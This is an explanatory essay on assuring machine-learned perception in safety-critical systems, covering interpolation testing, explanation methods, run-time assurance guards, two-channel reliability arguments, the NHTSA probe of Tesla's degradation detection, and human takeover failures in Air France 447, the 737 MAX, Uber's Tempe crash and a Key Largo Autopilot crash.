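Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, accepts that nobody can specify a perception network fully, but thinks that developers can still detect bad behaviour. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, proposes checking whether a network does anything strange between its training examples. For two neighbouring examples x₁ and x₂, the quantity to bound is

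max over α from 0 to 1 of | f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − (αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)) |

The developers search between two examples for the point where the network's output differs most from a straight line drawn between its outputs at those examples. Suppose a network that decides how hard to brake gives 80% for a pedestrian 10 metres away and 40% for one at 20 metres. At 15 metres the straight line gives 60%. If the network gives 10%, it has probably learned something odd. The developers then create a new example at the point where the difference is greatest, label it correctly, retrain the network and repeat the search until they find no more failures.

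Images have to be interpolated in terms of the scene, because averaging the pixels of two photographs of a pedestrian produces two half-transparent pedestrians rather than one halfway between them. Dietterich suggests describing each scene by parameters such as positions and speeds, and interpolating those. If a scene has *k* parameters, developers would compare each training case with about *k* of its most similar cases and search all the mixtures of them. They would also need a realistic simulator to turn the mixtures back into images.

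The proposal is attractive because it replaces a specification that nobody can write with a simple expectation of smoothness. But smooth behaviour is not always correct. A car should respond very differently to a pedestrian just behind a barrier and one just in front of it, so a large departure from the line may be right. A small departure guarantees little if the outputs at both ends are wrong, and the search does not cover situations outside the range of the examples. Dietterich also warns that the existing methods for computing the bound may not scale. He presented the idea as a thesis topic, so it is better seen as a research programme than as a tool car makers could use now.

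### What explanations can and cannot show

The usual explanation for an image network is a heat map, which marks the parts of the picture that most affected the output. The simplest way to make one is to cover each part in turn and record how far the network's pedestrian score falls. Other methods calculate how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the score. Another kind of explanation identifies the training examples that most influenced a decision.

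Both kinds can reveal shortcut learning, in which a network relies on something that merely tends to accompany the right answer. If most pedestrians in the training pictures are on zebra crossings, the detector may partly rely on the stripes and do worse when someone crosses elsewhere. A heat map that highlights the stripes would alert the developers, who could add pictures of people on plain asphalt and of empty crossings. The National Academies compare explanations to debuggers, which help programmers find mistakes in code. Like debuggers, explanations take a lot of human work, because someone has to look at the maps and recognise what is wrong.

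An explanation can also be plausible but false. To test a heat map, researchers can blot out the highlighted area and check whether the score falls more than when they blot out a random area of the same size. This test is imperfect because the network may react to the blot itself. Researchers can also replace the network's weights with random numbers. If the heat map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. Some popular methods have failed this second test because they mostly trace the edges in the picture.

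Interpretability researchers study a network's intermediate results. For example, they might train a small model to estimate the distance to a pedestrian from those results. If the estimates are accurate, the information is present, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to alter that information inside the network and check whether the output changes as expected.

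A faithful explanation of one decision doesn't guarantee that the next will be correct. A heat map that correctly highlights a pedestrian at noon does not establish that the network will detect the same person at dusk. For similar reasons, Goodloe is sceptical about using explanations as evidence of safety. Recordings of a network's workings help investigators after an accident, and technical details help developers debug, but it is unclear how either supports a claim of safety beforehand. Explanations for passengers may even do harm if they create unwarranted trust. Bloomfield and Rushby are somewhat more positive, and list explanations among several ways to reduce how much a design relies on learned perception.

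Searching directly for failures has clearer results than explanations do for finding faults before deployment. Dietterich describes a study in which a runway-detection network failed in only 0.6% of randomly sampled situations, but in 57.2% of those chosen by a search that concentrated on uncertain cases and the edges of known failures. Researchers could test whether explanations add something by planting a shortcut in a driving network and checking whether engineers with heat maps find it sooner than engineers without them.

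### Modular and end-to-end driving software

How much developers can check also depends on how they divide up the driving task. In modular software, one component detects objects, another tracks them, a third predicts their movements and a fourth plans a path. If a car brakes late for a child, engineers can look at each component's output to see, for example, whether the detector missed her or whether it reported her correctly and the predictor assumed she would stop. They can also write rules that a computer can check for some of the components, such as "The planned path must stay two metres from every reported pedestrian", although this rule does not help if the detector fails to report someone.

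An end-to-end model is a single network, or several trained together, that turns sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands. It can use cues that no engineer thought to list, such as a ball rolling out from behind a van, and its developers can train all of it for good driving rather than good detection. The purest version produces no list of objects, so if the car fails to brake for a child, nobody can look up whether the network detected the child.

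Many designs are somewhere in between. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a method that takes recorded traffic scenes, alters the paths of other vehicles to cause as much trouble as possible, and runs a complete driving system on the simulated laser-scanner data. Collisions rose by 376%. Dietterich calls the system "end-to-end", but the researchers could still measure its perception and its predictions. Both became less accurate, which gave the researchers some idea of where the trouble began. After they retrained the system with the altered scenes, its collision rate fell to 17.7%, which is still very high, though these scenes were deliberately far more dangerous than normal driving.

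Intermediate outputs are useful for checking a driving system only if the system uses them to drive. A developer can add an object list to an end-to-end model as a side product, and the list may include a child who has no effect on the planned path. This mismatch is easier to find in modular software, because the planner has to work from the list.

Vision-language-action models make the problem harder. Developers build them by taking large models trained on pictures and text and training them further to output driving actions. Some can also output a reason in words, such as "slowing for a child near the kerb". This is easier to read than a heat map but needs the same kind of test. Engineers could remove the child from the scene and check whether both the sentence and the braking change. If only the sentence changes, it did not explain the braking.

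Formal proof is unlikely to help much with foundation models soon. The National Academies consider it infeasible to scale existing verification methods enough to give meaningful safety guarantees for these models, and recommend a "trust but verify" approach. Separate software can still compare a model's planned path with the measured positions of obstacles before the car follows it, regardless of how the model produced the path.

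## Can simpler software guard a learned component?

Engineers who cannot verify a learned component can surround it with guards that they can verify. This works well when the guard needs only conventional instruments, such as those an aircraft uses to measure its position, but much less well on a city street, where the guard must also detect pedestrians.

### Two views of where assurance comes from

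Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability view. Its supporters trust the learned component as little as possible and rely on assured guards, which engineers have built and checked by conventional methods. In the trustworthiness view, engineers try to assure the learned component itself through careful training, testing and analysis, including robustness proofs.

Many teams fall between the two, depending on how much credit they give the learned component when arguing that the whole system is safe. One team might count on its detector to be right 999 times in 1,000 and rely on the guard for the rest. A stricter team would give the detector no credit and design the guard as if the detector could be wrong at any moment. Engineers took the strict approach long before machine learning, for purchased software whose origin they could not check.

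Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both views but stay close to the stricter one. They complain that people who rely on trustworthy components often don't realistically assess how much harm a failure could do or how confident they need to be of preventing it.

### A guarded design, step by step

Suppose a neural network flies a delivery drone that must stay inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map around its permitted airspace. A guarded design has these parts:

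- The learned controller chooses a speed and direction several times a second. Nobody has to verify it.
- The monitor takes the drone's position and speed from conventional navigation instruments and calculates the distance to the boundary.
- The switching rule determines when to take control away from the network.
- The assured backup is a conventional autopilot with very little to do: stop, hover and land.
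- The minimal risk condition is the stable state in which an intervention should end, here with the drone on the ground inside the geofence. For a driverless taxi, it might be parked at the roadside.

The switching rule has to leave the backup enough room. Say the drone flies at speed v, the backup needs t seconds to take over and then slows the drone at a rate a, and the measured position may be wrong by m metres. The switch must happen while the distance to the boundary is still at least

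d = vt + v²/(2a) + m

At 15 metres per second, with half a second to take over, a deceleration of 3 m/s² and a position error of 5 metres, this comes to 7.5 + 37.5 + 5 = 50 metres. The calculation holds regardless of what the network does, and engineers can check every term, for example by testing whether the drone slows that quickly in a tailwind.

They also need a rule for handing control back. If the network regained control at 51 metres, it might head straight for the boundary again. It is safer to wait until the drone is perhaps 100 metres away, or to end the flight. With the guard in place, the drone can no longer use the outer 50 metres of its airspace at full speed.

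Aerospace engineers call this run-time assurance. According to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the monitor and the backup keep that behavior from affecting safety. F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, endorses the approach.

Several groups have flight-tested run-time assurance. Ancel et al. (2024) describe NASA flight tests for unmanned aircraft in cities, in which the run-time assurance was independent of an unassured autopilot. The system also assessed risk during the flight and could start a contingency plan automatically or through the pilot. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), researchers trained neural networks by trial and error to inspect a spacecraft, then tested them on unmanned aircraft while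 a guard enforced limits on position and velocity.

A guard protects only against hazards that someone has turned into a constraint. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) therefore uses Leveson's accident theory to identify the constraints for a network that flies aircraft in formation, then adds guards against collisions and geofence violations.

Flight tests like these can show that the parts work together on real hardware, but they can hardly measure how often a guard misses a dangerous output. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of them, engineers would need to see it catch all of about 300. If the network produces one every 1,000 hours, that would take about 300,000 hours of flying. Engineers therefore have to create dangerous outputs on purpose, for example by replacing the network with software written to steer toward the boundary.

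### How much protection a guard adds

Take a component that gives a dangerous output once per 1,000 hours. The rate at which dangerous outputs get past the guard is

(dangerous outputs per hour) × (share of them that the guard misses)

Suppose a learned component in a car produces a dangerous output once every 1,000 hours, and the guard misses 1% of these outputs for reasons unrelated to the component's own errors. One then gets through every 100,000 hours. If the guard uses the same camera as the component, low sun can blind both at once, which is called a common-cause failure. The guard might then miss 30% of the dangerous outputs, and one would get through about every 3,300 hours. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, the independent guard would miss one dangerous output every ten days, while the guard that shares a camera would miss about three a day.

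Ordinary tests may not show which of these guards a company has. In good light, both might miss only 1% of hazards. Engineers will see the 30% miss rate only if they test the guard in situations where the component fails.

Guards also raise false alarms. If a guard checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, it will intervene needlessly about every 28 hours, or 36 times for each dangerous output. For a drone, a needless landing is mostly a nuisance, but a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. If engineers make the guard less sensitive to avoid this, it will also miss more dangerous outputs.

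### Littlewood and Rushby's "possibly perfect" guard

Suppose a system has two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Each channel fails on one demand in 10,000, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. Both channels will fail together on one demand in 100 million only if their failures are statistically independent.

But some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, each channel fails on 1% of those, and neither ever fails on the rest. Each channel still fails once in 10,000 demands overall. On a hard demand, both fail with a probability of 1% × 1%, so they fail together once in a million demands. That is 100 times more often than the once in 100 million found by multiplying their overall failure rates, even though the channels share no parts and separate teams may have built them.

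Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying is legitimate. Channel A is an ordinary system that fails on a demand with probability p_A. Channel B is so simple, and its engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be perfect, meaning that it would never fail on any demand. If p_B is the probability that it is not perfect, then

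P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

If B is perfect, the system does not fail. If B is imperfect, we assume the worst case, in which B fails every time A does. The system then fails only when A fails on a demand and B is imperfect. These two conditions are independent because a hard demand makes A more likely to fail but cannot change whether B is perfect, which was settled when the engineers finished building it.

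If A gives a dangerous output once per 1,000 hours and engineers are 99% confident that B is perfect, the limit is again one per 100,000 hours. But in any large fleet, a guard that misses 1% of dangerous outputs will let a few through, while a possibly perfect guard has a 99% chance of never letting one through and a 1% chance of having a flaw that every vehicle shares.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* that one kind of dependence remains. Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them tend to be correlated. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the engineers understood the requirements, in which case p_A is 0.0001 and p_B is 0.01. If they misunderstood them, p_A is 0.01 and p_B is 0.5. Multiplying the average p_A by the average p_B gives about 6 in 100,000. But the average of the products, which is what matters,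 is about 50 in 100,000, nearly eight times higher. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, estimates of three quantities are enough to calculate a safe upper limit that allows for this dependence.

They also cover faults of commission, in which a channel acts when it should not. Adding a channel does not help against these, because either channel can stop the system by mistake.

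The result is useful for a geofence guard, which engineers can make very simple, but not for a guard that relies on learned perception. Nobody could plausibly claim that such a guard will never miss a pedestrian, so p_B is practically 1 and the limit is p_A, the failure rate without any guard. The guard may still prevent many accidents, but engineers would have to measure how many.

### Guards that have to perceive

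On a street, a guard needs a description of where the road, the vehicles and the people are, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a local model. Conventional software can check a planned path against this model. But if the model comes from the same learned detector that the driving software uses, a child the detector misses will be missing from both the guard's model and the driving software's. Bloomfield and Rushby judge the main designs roughly as follows.

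| Design | Can engineers assure it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driving software alone | No | Nothing catches its errors |
| With a path checker that uses the same local model | No | The checker cannot protect anyone the detector misses |
| With a path checker that has its own learned perception | No | Both detectors may miss the same person |
| With a path checker, and two different perception systems feeding one local model | Weakly | Combining the two can introduce new errors |
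| With a conventional emergency brake | Yes | Stops are abrupt, and the brake covers only some hazards |
| With the brake, the path checker and both perception systems | Yes | The brake has the same gaps, but acts less often |

The "yes" in the last two rows applies only to hazards that the brake can detect without learned perception, for example by radar. Many crashes involve other hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against side-on collisions at intersections.

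They also give the counterargument that only a few responses are possible in the last second, mainly braking and swerving, so the guard does not need to recognise 37 kinds of crash. This is fairly convincing for braking, but swerving safely requires knowing what is beside the car, which brings back the perception problem.

Nuclear power stations combine refined and crude protection in layers. A control system runs the plant, and a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe limits without shutting it down. If that is not enough, an assured shutdown system stops the reactor. The limitation system does not need strong assurance, because its purpose is to make expensive shutdowns rare.

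Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same layers for cars. The driving software might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and be prepared to drive over it. The emergency brake, which cannot tell a box from a rock, would then stop the car abruptly. A middle layer that treated the box as an unknown obstacle could have changed lanes earlier. The driving software also has to avoid manoeuvres that are safe but would trigger the brake.

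Different types of sensor help because they tend to fail in different conditions. Low sun can blind a camera but does not affect radar. The software must also combine the sensors' data well. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle in Arizona. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next few seconds, the software repeatedly changed its classification of her, from vehicle to "other", back to vehicle and then to bicycle, so it never correctly predicted her path. Developers now use better methods of combining sensor data, but Bloomfield and Rushby write that nobody knows how to assure them.

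A guard might avoid this error by keeping the car out of a generous box around every object, without classifying any of them. This is simpler than recognising a cyclist and estimating where she is looking, so it ought to be more reliable, but that is hard to prove. A guard with its own local model will also sometimes conflict with the driving software when nothing is wrong.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

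A guard can also check whether the component is in a situation like those it was trained for. One common method compares the network's intermediate results for a new picture with those for the training pictures. If they differ too much, the guard raises an alarm. Dietterich reports major improvements in such methods and considers them mature, but adds that none is guaranteed to detect everything new.

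This method can detect only differences that the network has learned to represent. An ordinary road with a thin cable stretched across it may produce the usual intermediate results and be classed as familiar. Novelty is also a poor measure of danger. The network may easily detect a purple lorry unlike any in its training pictures, yet miss a person in a grey coat who looks like people in hundreds of them.

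Researchers often benchmark these methods by setting the threshold to accept 95% of familiar pictures and measuring how many unfamiliar ones the method wrongly accepts. Even a method with a perfect score would raise a false alarm on the other 5% of familiar pictures, which is one every two seconds on average for a camera that takes ten pictures a second. A car would need a threshold that raises far fewer false alarms, or a rule that waits for several alarms in a row, but either would make the method miss more unfamiliar pictures. Scores also depend on the test pictures, since a method that distinguishes lorries from cats may not notice light fog. These alarms therefore seem better suited to slowing the car down than to triggering an emergency stop.

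Bloomfield and Rushby favour a different approach, in which the software continuously predicts what the sensors should detect next and treats a large error as a surprise. In an example inspired by a 2020 Tesla crash in Taiwan, a car suddenly stops detecting a vehicle it has tracked for some time. The software could infer that something undetected is in the way, such as a white lorry against white clouds, and respond cautiously. This works for sudden changes, but if fog thickens slowly, each prediction may be only slightly wrong, so the software registers no surprise.

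### Small operational domains

A guard is easier to build for a narrow range of conditions. A car that starts braking after half a second and slows at 6 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 93 metres from 110 km/h. A short-range radar linked to the emergency brake may be enough in town traffic, but a freeway guard must detect obstacles much farther away and can respond more gently, by reducing speed.

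Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest several assured guards, each for its own "micro-ODD", a small part of the operational design domain. Another assured component has to recognise which micro-ODD the car is in, because a guard designed for town driving would react far too late on a freeway. They think this task may be simple enough to do without learned software. That is plausible for telling a freeway from a side street, since a map and the car's position are almost enough, but much less plausible for judging visibility, because the car has to estimate how much its sensors are failing to detect.

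Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. A shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not need to recognise pedestrians, so a conventional guard is enough.

### Tesla's degradation detection

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating a guard that has to judge visibility. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) is a driver assistance system that a human must supervise, and it detects the road ahead using only cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system. This system, in effect the monitor, should recognise when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver, who is the backup.

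NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. On 18 March it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles. The upgrade could lead to a recall, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026).

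In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This pattern is to be expected when a guard shares its cameras with the component it guards. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

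Tesla began developing an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash happened. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, so it would have made no difference to at least six. The nine crashes do not show how often the system fails, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often it has warned drivers in time. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

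In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the missing counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the guard, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asked how many of their training images showed fog, glare or dust, so the guard itself appears to be a learned component. If it is, Littlewood and Rushby's result can't be used to claim that it makes the system more reliable.

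NHTSA also asks about several of Tesla's choices regarding the guard. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks why. It also requests everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a use for radar, but it does not show that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Tesla has said that a newer technique, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the problem with glare, and NHTSA has requested the test results.

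The agency also wants to know how Tesla reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes caused the software to miss more real hazards. On the day of the letter, NHTSA closed a separate 2022 evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). If false alarms have done little harm so far, Tesla may have room to make the guard more sensitive.

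Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on the nine crashes, the radar document and needless braking. The extension did not cover the counts of alarms and misses. Outsiders may never see those counts, since Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold marked parts of an earlier response in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024). As of early December 2026, no recall or closure of the investigation appears to have been made public.

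## Can a pilot or driver take over when automation fails?

Many designs rely on a person to take over when automation fails. Tesla's degradation detection, for instance, helps only if the driver responds to its warning in time. Airline pilots train for emergencies and often have minutes to deal with one, while drivers rarely train for them and may have two seconds. Yet even trained crews have lost aircraft they could have saved, partly for reasons that "Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) described.

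### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge studied people who supervise automated industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. The operator has to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments. After years of only monitoring, the same operator may make it swing above and below the target, as a beginner does. Yet a takeover calls for more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong.

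To take over, the operator also needs to know the current state of the system. Operators of manually controlled plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly must act on very little information. Staff who advise driverless taxis remotely have the same problem.

Monitoring is no easier, because people tend to miss more after the first half hour. In Norman Mackworth's best-known experiment, published in 1948, people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each later half hour. Citing Mackworth's experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. "Cannot" is too strong, since people still caught nearly three quarters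 of the jumps. But a driver may do worse, because the hand made a double jump about 24 times an hour, while a driver may go for weeks without having to correct the car.

Bainbridge's most serious irony is that the operator must check a machine installed because it does the job better. If the computer decides faster and uses more information than the operator, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Learned driving software makes even this difficult. When a car approaches a stopped lorry without slowing, the driver can't tell whether the network has missed the lorry or the car is about to brake, and by the time the driver is sure, it may be too late to stop.

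Her remedies included regular manual control, simulator practice and automation that "should fail obviously", since an automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault and make it harder to notice. She did not expect people to handle failures that develop within seconds. Those failures need a reliable automatic response, and engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

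*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to training, procedures and design and, like Hollnagel, treats variation in how people work as useful. Bainbridge had noticed a related irony: companies train operators to follow instructions, then count on them to be intelligent when the instructions don't cover a situation.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. This account follows the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation agency. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit.

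| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | One copilot takes manual control and raises the nose |
| 11 s | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The speed display on the left works again |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the pilot selects full thrust and raises the nose |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain is back in the cockpit, and the stall warning stops |
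| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Recovering requires lowering the nose, but the pilot mostly held it up, and neither copilot ever mentioned the stall warning. In the last seconds the aircraft was falling at about 200 km/h with its nose 16 degrees above the horizon.

The cockpit displays made the problem harder to diagnose because they showed neither a message that the airspeeds disagreed nor the angle at which the wing met the air. The computers also treated that angle as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid and the warning came back.

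The copilots had never practised manual flying or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. This is close to what Bainbridge predicted. But lack of time does not explain the accident, because all the speed displays were working again after about a minute. By then, the copilots' first reactions had created a second, worse emergency, which they did not recognise.

Regulators and manufacturers had assumed that a crew would steady the aircraft, identify the fault, and then apply the right procedure. BEA concluded that one profound surprise can defeat all three steps. In hardware terms, the crew's separate layers of protection had a common-cause failure. Other crews had also repeatedly failed to apply the procedure after losing their airspeed readings, and the industry had not noticed the pattern.

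### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX accidents began with automation that acted when it should not have. A function called MCAS pushed the nose down if the wing seemed to be meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time, and Boeing left the function out of the pilots' manual.

On 29 October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, the captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less effectively. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 another false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

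Boeing had assumed that pilots would treat any such fault as a runaway of the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS moved. This was a known emergency, and Boeing expected them to flip two switches to cut the stabiliser's electric power. Safety assessments allowed them about four seconds to react. A US congressional committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. In the real aircraft, the crew also had to deal with several alarms about speed and altitude.

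One crew did cope with the same fault on the same aircraft the day before the Lion Air crash, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them find the switches. The Ethiopian crew, who flew after Boeing had publicised the problem, knew the procedure and also used the switches. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not physically turn the manual trim wheel, so they could not complete the procedure. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

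The Air France 447 and 737 MAX crashes both involved conventional software that was opaque to the pilots but not to its designers. Bloomfield and Rushby count both among the accidents that arise from interactions between parts. Boeing's engineers knew exactly when MCAS would act, and the company could have removed much of the opacity by adding a few pages to a manual. The maker of a learned driving system could not fully describe the system's behavior in a manual.

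### Uber in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 did contain learned components. According to the US accident investigators' report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), the car was travelling at 45 mph in the dark when it detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The changes of classification already described also hampered the software's prediction of her path, because each one made it discard her earlier positions. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design did not account for jaywalkers.

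The software identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency manoeuvre, to prevent needless braking and give the operator time to act. After that second, a collision was unavoidable, and the software was designed not to use emergency braking in that case. The car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact.

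Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the crash with the factory system on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The operator, the only remaining safeguard, was on the second lap of a fixed test route and was looking down towards a phone. The operator looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car travelled more than 100 metres between first detecting the pedestrian and the impact. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes firmly needs about 60 metres to stop from 45 mph. A human may have been able to see the pedestrian only some time after the radar did, but the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less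 severe.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and found that Uber had done too little to prevent it. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one (Fortune, 2019). A second person would have had little to do on most laps, which may be why the cut seemed reasonable.

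Uber later restored Volvo's braking system. Fortune reports that Uber also told investigators its revised software would have recognised the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

### A Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the driver is always supposed to supervise it. On 25 April 2019, a Model S on Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The parked car struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts both sides accepted.

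The driver had pressed the accelerator, which raised the speed from the 45 mph limit set by Autopilot to 62 mph. The display had shown a warning that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, which is about 11 seconds at that speed.

The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the parked car and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound a warning. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash, with only a visual alert, while the driver was looking at the floor. The car travelled about 46 metres in that time. Even a driver who braked the instant the alert appeared would have needed about 50 metres to stop.

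In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention, an event called a "strikeout". He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

NHTSA later found the same weakness across the fleet. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida quotes NHTSA's conclusion that Autopilot combined "weak usage controls and high control authority", meaning that the car did so much of the driving that people relaxed, and it did too little to check on them. NHTSA also considered the name "Autopilot" misleading. It judged that an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data.

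In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. The remedy was a software update that added more prominent alerts, extra checks and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It did not confine Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to the highways where Tesla's manual says it is meant to be used. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, and soon counted 20 crashes in updated cars. The update therefore did not solve the problem, but judging whether it helped would require the number of miles driven before and after it.

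### How quickly drivers take over

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation, most of them in simulators. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and the request was audible, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

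Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over from the automation at 70 mph when nothing dangerous was happening. Their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds and were longer when they had been reading. The drivers had no reason to hurry, so the slowest times are weak evidence of how people respond in emergencies. Still, a designer who allows only enough time for the average driver will leave many people too little. At 70 mph, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than 300 metres in ten.

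These times start at a request to take over and mostly end when the driver touches the wheel or a pedal, which can happen before the driver understands the situation. The drivers in Tempe and Key Largo got no useful request because the automation did not detect its own failure in time. A driver in that position must be watching closely enough to notice the failure before they can react to it.

Drivers may become worse at catching the automation's errors as those errors become rarer. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 100 miles and an alert driver misses 1% of them, so one error gets through every 10,000 miles. An update then makes errors ten times rarer, but the driver relaxes and misses 20%, so one gets through every 5,000 miles. The car and driver together are now twice as dangerous, even though the software is better. If errors become 100 times rarer than at first and the driver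 still misses 20%, one gets through every 50,000 miles, so further improvement can eventually make the car and driver safer than they were before the update.

### Watching the hands or the eyes

In 2019 Tesla monitored drivers by measuring torque, the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. This method is cheap, but it doesn't measure whether the driver is paying attention. In a motion after the Key Largo trial, Tesla (2025) described the driver as searching for his phone with one hand while holding the wheel with the other. A torque sensor can register such a driver as present.

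In 2022, the American Automobile Association compared cars that monitor the driver with a camera aimed at the face with cars that monitor the steering wheel. It tested two cars of each kind on a California toll road, with drivers who deliberately stopped paying attention. When the drivers looked down with their hands off the wheel, the camera systems warned them about 50 seconds sooner on average, which is almost a mile of driving at 60 mph. Four cars are a small sample, but the gap is large and easy to explain, since only the camera systems can estimate where the driver is looking.

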